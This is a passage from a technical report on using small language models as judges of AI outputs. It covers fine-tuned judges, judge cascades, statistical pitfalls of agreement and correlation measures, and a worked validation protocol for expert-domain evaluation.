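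The trained judges also responded little to new instructions. When the prompt told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before giving a verdict, both kept to their training format and wrote no explanation first. Auto-J and Prometheus checked facts about as well with their usual general prompt as with one written for fact-checking.

Huang and colleagues tested the classifier argument by training DeBERTa, a much smaller and older model that outputs only a label, on the same examples. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, against 82.4% for a trained Vicuna model that writes its verdicts. The two models' choices were much closer to each other than to GPT-4's. On Auto-J's test, however, DeBERTa scored only 31.7% against the Vicuna judge's 47.6%, so some judging tasks need more than a simple classifier.

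All four judges did worse than guessing on pairs in which the wrong answer was more fluent or detailed. Their base models were weak by current standards, which may explain part of this result.

Newer models can fail in the same way. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained two small models to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. Both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. But a simple rule based on a boundary in the text found the right step in all but one of the records, and training had taught both models to rely on that boundary. When the researchers added text that continued the task past it, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell by 98 to 99 points and Qwen3-8B's by 31 to 36, depending on the training run. Before training, the same text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points.

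Trained judges can also go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most did poorly on answers from models newer than those in their training data, and that all did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen. Judges trained with DPO did better on answers from older or newer models.

Girrbach and colleagues included two families of trained judges in their scoring tests, Prometheus 2 and Selene. Atla built Selene on Llama models. On a scale from 1 to 5, Selene 8B gave both answers in a pair the same score 59% of the time, compared with 43% for the general-purpose Llama3 8B. When the scores differed, both models ranked the answers correctly about 57% of the time, so by this measure training did not make the judge's rankings more accurate.

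Girrbach and colleagues conclude that specialised judges do not surpass general ones. This is slightly too strong, because across ten sets of pairs the specialised 70-billion-parameter Selene averaged 78% with written scores, while the general Llama 3.3 70B averaged 76%.

Prometheus 2 lost more from its training. It ranked 66% of the pairs correctly with the scoring format it was trained on. When the researchers asked only for a number or a "yes" and read the probabilities, its accuracy fell to 0% and 7%, respectively, because it did not follow the prompts. A probe trained on its internal activations still reached 73%, so the model had kept useful information about the answers but could no longer output it in a new format.

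### A judge trained on physicians' scores

Buckley and colleagues introduced PrecepTron in September 2026. It is the most relevant test of training for expert judgement because it learned from experts, not from another model. It is a trained version of Qwen3-32B, which is too large to count as small in this report, but it runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

The training leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. This method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, writes the correction to a table of weights as the product of two thin tables:

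**new weights = original weights + 2 × (B × A)**

In PrecepTron, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training therefore adjusts 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million, which makes the judge less able to memorise a small set of examples.

Each marking scheme has its own correction, so two diagnostic tasks with the same scheme share one. Buckley and colleagues trained the judge on 2 to 46 medical cases per task, each with several scored responses. High scores were much more common than low ones, so they repeated the rarer scores in training. Without this step, kappa on consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, averaged over three training runs, although the share of scores close to the physicians' barely changed.

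The table shows how often each judge's score fell within the study's margin of the physicians' score, with weighted kappa in brackets. The last column compares physicians with one another on the responses that at least two of them scored.

| Task | Before training | After training | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, published teaching cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
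| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point scale | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Decisions about treatment | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Diagnoses, emergency department | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

Agreement within the margin rose on every task, and on three it matched or exceeded agreement between physicians, but kappa fell on emergency cases. Prompting did not bring the same gains. Adding five scored examples to the prompt lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and an automatic search for a better prompt lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

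It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from learning how generously these physicians mark. Buckley and colleagues did not compare training with simple score calibration on the same physicians' scores, which would have helped to separate the two.

The results are also weak evidence of how well PrecepTron would handle new tasks. Buckley and colleagues tested it on unseen cases, but with marking schemes it had been trained on. For diagnostic reasoning, it was trained on 93 responses to two cases and tested on only four new cases. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human marking, but those studies supplied the tasks it was trained on. Under the published protocol, users with a new task should collect roughly 50 to 100 physician-scored responses and check the judge again. Nobody has shown that PrecepTron can apply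 an unfamiliar marking scheme better than an untrained model.

The obvious next experiment for small judges is to train Qwen3.5-9B in the same way. Before any training, this newer, smaller model agreed with the physicians more often than Qwen3-32B on four of the five tasks.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can keep a small judge's confident verdicts and send the other cases to a stronger judge, rather than try to improve the small judge at everything. Huang and colleagues tried this arrangement, called a cascade, in 2024. They matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost by sending it the cases where their trained judge was least confident.

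Li and colleagues built a newer cascade from JEV and GPT-6. JEV compares each pair in both orders, and the cascade averages the two probabilities for each answer. For example, if JEV gives answer A a probability of 96% when A comes first and 90% when it comes second, the average is 93%. This is above the 90% threshold, so the cascade accepts JEV's choice of A. If the average for the preferred answer is below 90%, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict. JEV costs less than half a percent of what GPT-6 does, but it may not be small, because its developer, TypeSafe, has not published its size.

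| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| *JudgeBench* (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new tests (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

An earlier version of the study, with 510 pairs, reported that the cascade kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of its cost. The cascade looks better on the larger sample mainly because that sample has a higher share of RewardBench pairs, which JEV judges well. Li and colleagues chose the two new tests because JEV is weak on them, and used stricter thresholds of 95% and 99%. On these tests, the cascade matched GPT-6 but saved only a quarter of the cost.

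The cascade can beat the stronger judge because the two make different mistakes. Cases sent to GPT-6 get GPT-6's verdict, so only the cases that JEV keeps can change the result:

**cascade accuracy − GPT-6's accuracy = share kept where only JEV is right − share kept where only GPT-6 is right**

A low threshold saves more money but risks increasing the second share. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on about 100 labelled examples from the task itself, allowing for chance. In one sample of 100 pairs, a threshold of 90% lost exactly two points compared with GPT-6. The true loss could plausibly have been 4.3 points, so the rule gave 95% instead. In simulations, this allowance cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

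### When the small judge is confidently wrong

A cascade can't catch its first judge's confident mistakes because it never sends those cases to the stronger judge. Confidence shows how strongly a model favours one verdict, not whether it has the knowledge to reach it. A judge that hasn't learned the right pH may still confidently accept a well-written answer that gives the wrong one.

Li and colleagues found that JEV was confidently wrong more often when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. At 90% confidence or more, it was wrong on 7.9% of these pairs, against 1.5% of pairs in which the right answer was more elaborate. With a 90% threshold, the cascade scored one point below GPT-6. Raising the threshold to 99% closed the gap, but the cascade then sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6.

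When judging general answers without a reference, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% to 96%. JEV's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could separate its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

Some other cheap judges make worse first stages than JEV. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model as the first stage, the cascade scored 2.8 points above GPT-6 on RewardBench but 6.7 points below it on JudgeBench. The threshold was set on a sample with twice as many RewardBench pairs as JudgeBench pairs, and the cascade accepted too many of Skywork's mistakes on JudgeBench, the harder test. With GPT-4.1 mini as the first stage, the cascade stayed within a point of GPT-6 on both tests, but it sent 92% of the JudgeBench pairs to the second stage and saved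 less than 2% of the cost on that test.

Sending a case to a stronger judge also doesn't help if that judge makes the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on nine sets of human-marked work, including essays, conversations and chemistry answers. On the items where JEV's wrong verdicts were most confident, three low-priced language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, cascades that began with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Replacing the second judge with a more expensive model from the same companies didn't help much either.

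On *JudgeBench*, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. Those questions have answers that a more capable model can work out. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's items required the judge to match how human raters used a scale. On these items, the larger models tended to differ from the raters in the same direction as JEV. A stronger judge can therefore supply missing knowledge, but experts still have to provide any standard that neither model has learned.

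## Why do the usual checks miss these failures?

Developers usually check a small judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, running it twice or looking up its score on a public benchmark. A judge can do well on all three and still be unable to rank two good answers.

### Agreement without the close pairs

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa for their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 80.9% of the pairs but had a kappa of 0.396. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

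Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common, two raters would agree by chance a third of the time, and 81% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.71. Ties probably account for most of the rest, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, GPT-4's agreement was 66% instead of 85%. With three equally common verdicts, 66% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, about what the best judges score here.

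When the only two verdicts are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond that rate. Kappa matters most when one verdict is rare, as in the Singapore test of feedback on Python programs.

### Correlation hides leniency and easy questions

Correlation doesn't measure how strict or lenient a judge is, as Zhu (2026) illustrates in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each containing a random subset of the ten required points, and often replaced a missing point with a plausible but different statement on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which points each answer contained, and 180 of its replies were usable. Its total scores correlated at 0.92 with the true totals, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. With a pass mark of six,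 one in ten of its pass-or-fail decisions was wrong.

Developers without labels sometimes borrow reliability statistics from educational testing, such as KR-20, which measures whether answers that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others. On Zhu's answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the true ones, so it could not be used to distinguish a lenient judge from a perfect one. When Zhu ran simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how widely the answers varied in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

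Correlation also mixes two skills: recognising which questions get poor answers from every model, and recognising the best answer to one question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. It picked the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

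Four other judges and the newer GPT-5.2 show the same drop on a sample of 500 questions. GPT-4.1-mini's correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.47, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.47 to 0.27. Landesberg also calculated that GPT-4.1-mini achieved 44% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and Gemini 24%. The reference scores came with the dataset and are only a proxy for quality.

### Stable verdicts can be wrong

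Running a judge twice detects random variation but not bias. Qwen3 8B, for example, repeated nearly all its verdicts while favouring one position. Checking that a judge ignores irrelevant changes is also insufficient, because a judge that ignores every change will pass. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on small edits to texts in four domains. The judges scored 0.945 for stability when edits changed only the style, but 0.319 for responsiveness when edits changed the substance. They usually detected edits that broadened a claim, but largely missed those that made it more definite. In medicine, such an edit could change "may reduce mortality" to "reduces mortality".

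Several judges can also agree with one another without being accurate. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people assess analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another more than the people did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Yet each model's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score.

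The low agreement among the human raters makes those correlations hard to interpret. If the three raters' errors were independent, then with an alpha of 0.09, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.48 with their average score. The models may have shared a mistaken standard, but the human scores are too noisy to show how mistaken it was.

### One benchmark, one group of people

Eleven of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges had best and worst ranks at least four places apart across the three benchmarks. MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Among the cheaper judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked fifteenth on MT-Bench and sixth on RewardBench, while Qwen3 8B ranked eighteenth or lower on all three.

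Chance explains some of this movement. Judges with neighbouring ranks differ by an average of 0.007 in kappa on MT-Bench, compared with 0.030 on JudgeBench, so a small change in kappa on MT-Bench can move a judge several places.

The choice of human raters can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average scores were reliable, so they weren't rating at random. They seem to have applied a different standard, since the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did. A judge's agreement with the public therefore can't be used to measure its agreement with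 specialists.

### Too many obvious failures

Easy pairs can raise a judge's score without any improvement on hard ones. Landesberg's dataset also contained one deliberately bad answer to each question. Including these answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, it ordered them correctly in 98.2% of the pairs containing a bad answer, but in only 67.6% of the pairs of similar answers.

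Suppose a test set contains 80 pairs with an obvious failure and 20 close pairs. A judge with those two accuracies would get about 92% right overall. A judge that guessed at random on every close pair would still get about 89%. Overall accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a judge with some ability to compare good answers from one with none.

Yagubyan avoided this problem in *The Coin Flip Judge?* by choosing pairs in which both answers were strong, with the two sets averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Such a test understates how well a judge performs in ordinary use, where many pairs are easier, but it measures the ability a developer needs when comparing two good systems.

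### Ranking systems and grading answers

A judge that often misjudges single answers can still rank whole systems well if its errors are unrelated to which system wrote the answer, because such errors largely cancel over hundreds of answers. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least for the ranking, because the answers are so close in quality.

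In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots, with one user's vote on each pair. The table gives each judge's agreement with the votes (kappa) and how many of the 36 pairs of chatbots it ranked in the opposite order to the voters.

| Judge | Kappa on single pairs | Chatbot pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
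| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite, both low-cost models, agreed poorly with single votes but ranked the chatbots almost as the voters did. GPT-6 Luna, also low-cost, failed at both. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored Anthropic's chatbots 24.5 points higher than the voters did, and every other provider's chatbots lower. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have contributed. These results measure agreement with popular taste, so they don't show that Haiku judges correctness better than Opus.

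Collecting more verdicts can't remove this kind of error. Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of chatbots. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably picked the voters' winner in 22 of them. Luna did so in only seven, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

Adding a second judge didn't reliably help either. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same wrong conclusion on the same pair of chatbots, so requiring them to agree removed no errors. Requiring agreement with Luna left conclusions on only eight of the 23 pairs, and seven of those were right. A developer without human labels could not have known which of these cases applied.

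Wang and colleagues measure errors that depend on the system with a bias index. They take the judge's signed error for each system, as in the section on leniency, and compare the extremes:

**bias index = highest signed error − lowest signed error**

GPT-4.1-nano's signed errors were −14.5 points for o3, −2.1 for DeepSeek R1 and −0.7 for Grok 4, so its index is 13.8. Nemotron Nano 8B's were −28.5, −26.5 and −30.0, so its index is only 3.5. The next table applies these errors to three invented expert scores.

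| System | Experts | GPT-4.1-nano | Nemotron Nano 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 62% | 47.5% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 57% | 56.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52% | 49.9% | 25.5% |

GPT-4.1-nano ranks the best system last. Nemotron ranks the systems correctly, even though its scores are far too low and it is less accurate than GPT-4.1-nano on individual criteria. It lowers every system's score by nearly the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Scoring bias can reverse the order of two systems only if the true gap between them is smaller than the bias index. The index covers only the systems tested, so a developer has to measure it again when adding a new one.

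A regular ranking doesn't prove the judgements behind it are sound. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four judges, including GPT-4o-mini, to score answers on five criteria and then overall. Scores on supposedly separate criteria, such as safety and style, usually correlated above 0.93. For GPT-4o-mini, the five scores left 26% of the variation in its overall verdicts unexplained. Converting the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess, still produced an almost perfectly regular ranking. Some of the correlation between criteria may be real, because good answers are often good in several ways, and the study had no human scores for comparison.

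### Correcting a measured pass rate

The pass-rate correction from the section on reasoning and votes has an equivalent form that uses sensitivity and specificity directly:

**true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Thakur and colleagues' estimates for Mistral 7B imply a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.74. Correcting a measured rate of 80% with these values gives (0.80 + 0.74 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.74 − 1), or 77%.

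That figure is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the specificity of 0.74 was measured on just 15 wrong answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.97. The corrected rate would then be between 66% and 83%, even if the other numbers were exact.

Chen, Lu and colleagues tested several corrections for judge error in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They estimated how often voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each trial, they used the human votes on a random 10% of the pairs to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted how often a 90% confidence interval contained the true win rate.

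Without correction, a judge's interval contained the true win rate only by luck. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the opponent, GPT-4o-mini's interval never contained the true rate, while GPT-5.2's almost always did because its errors happened to cancel. When the opponent was Qwen3-235B, both judges' intervals always missed. A judge that gives the right win rate for one pair of systems may therefore give the wrong one for another.

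The formula above produced intervals that always contained the true rate, but they were nearly useless because they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The formula divides by the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1, and in these tests that sum ranged from 1.14 to 1.46. At 1.14, the formula divides by 0.14, which makes sampling errors about seven times larger.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. If a judge accepts 82 of 100 labelled answers and experts accept 78, the developer subtracts four points from the judge's rate on the unlabelled answers. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human ones less well. Chen and colleagues obtained intervals 27 to 30 points wide with this version and two equivalent methods. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem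 to have added almost no precision.

### A test for expert work

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks as a minimum: reporting kappa, showing pairs in both orders, repeating each judgement at least three times, using two different kinds of benchmark, and looking for position bias in any very repeatable judge. For expert work, a developer also needs specialists' labels on close pairs from the actual task.

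Suppose a company wants to use a small model as a judge to compare two versions of a chemistry assistant. It could take 200 real questions and collect one answer from each version, leaving out pairs in which one answer is plainly broken. Three chemists, who don't know which version wrote which answer, each choose the better one or declare a tie. The company then runs the judge three times on each pair in each order, for a total of 1,200 calls, using the same prompt and settings it will use in practice and with response caching turned off.

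For 50 of the pairs, someone also writes padded versions of both the weaker and the stronger answer. A chemist checks that the padding adds nothing useful. Comparing each padded answer with the unpadded version of the other answer, in both orders, takes another 200 calls.

| What to calculate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with two chemists who agree, beside the third chemist's agreement on the same pairs | Ability to apply the expert standard |
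| Share of verdicts that change between identical runs | Random variation |
| Further changes when the answers swap places | Effect of order |
| Change in accuracy when the weaker answer is padded, and when the stronger one is | Preference for length, or dislike of it |
| Judge's win rate for the new version minus the chemists' | Bias towards one version |

The first comparison should rotate through the three chemists, so that each is compared with the other two. If the chemists rarely agree, the test can't show whether the judge is good, and they need to settle on a standard first. If 150 usable pairs remain and the judge is right on 65% of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 57% to 73%, so the company should decide in advance what accuracy it needs. It should also use pairs outside the test to improve the prompt.

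If the judge will pass or fail single answers, the company also needs a labelled set with many unacceptable answers. Even with 50 unacceptable answers, a measured specificity of 74% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. At Wang and colleagues' prices for GPT-4.1-nano, the 1,400 calls in the pairwise test would cost less than a dollar, even with prompts three times as long. At ten minutes per pair, labelling would take the chemists 100 hours.
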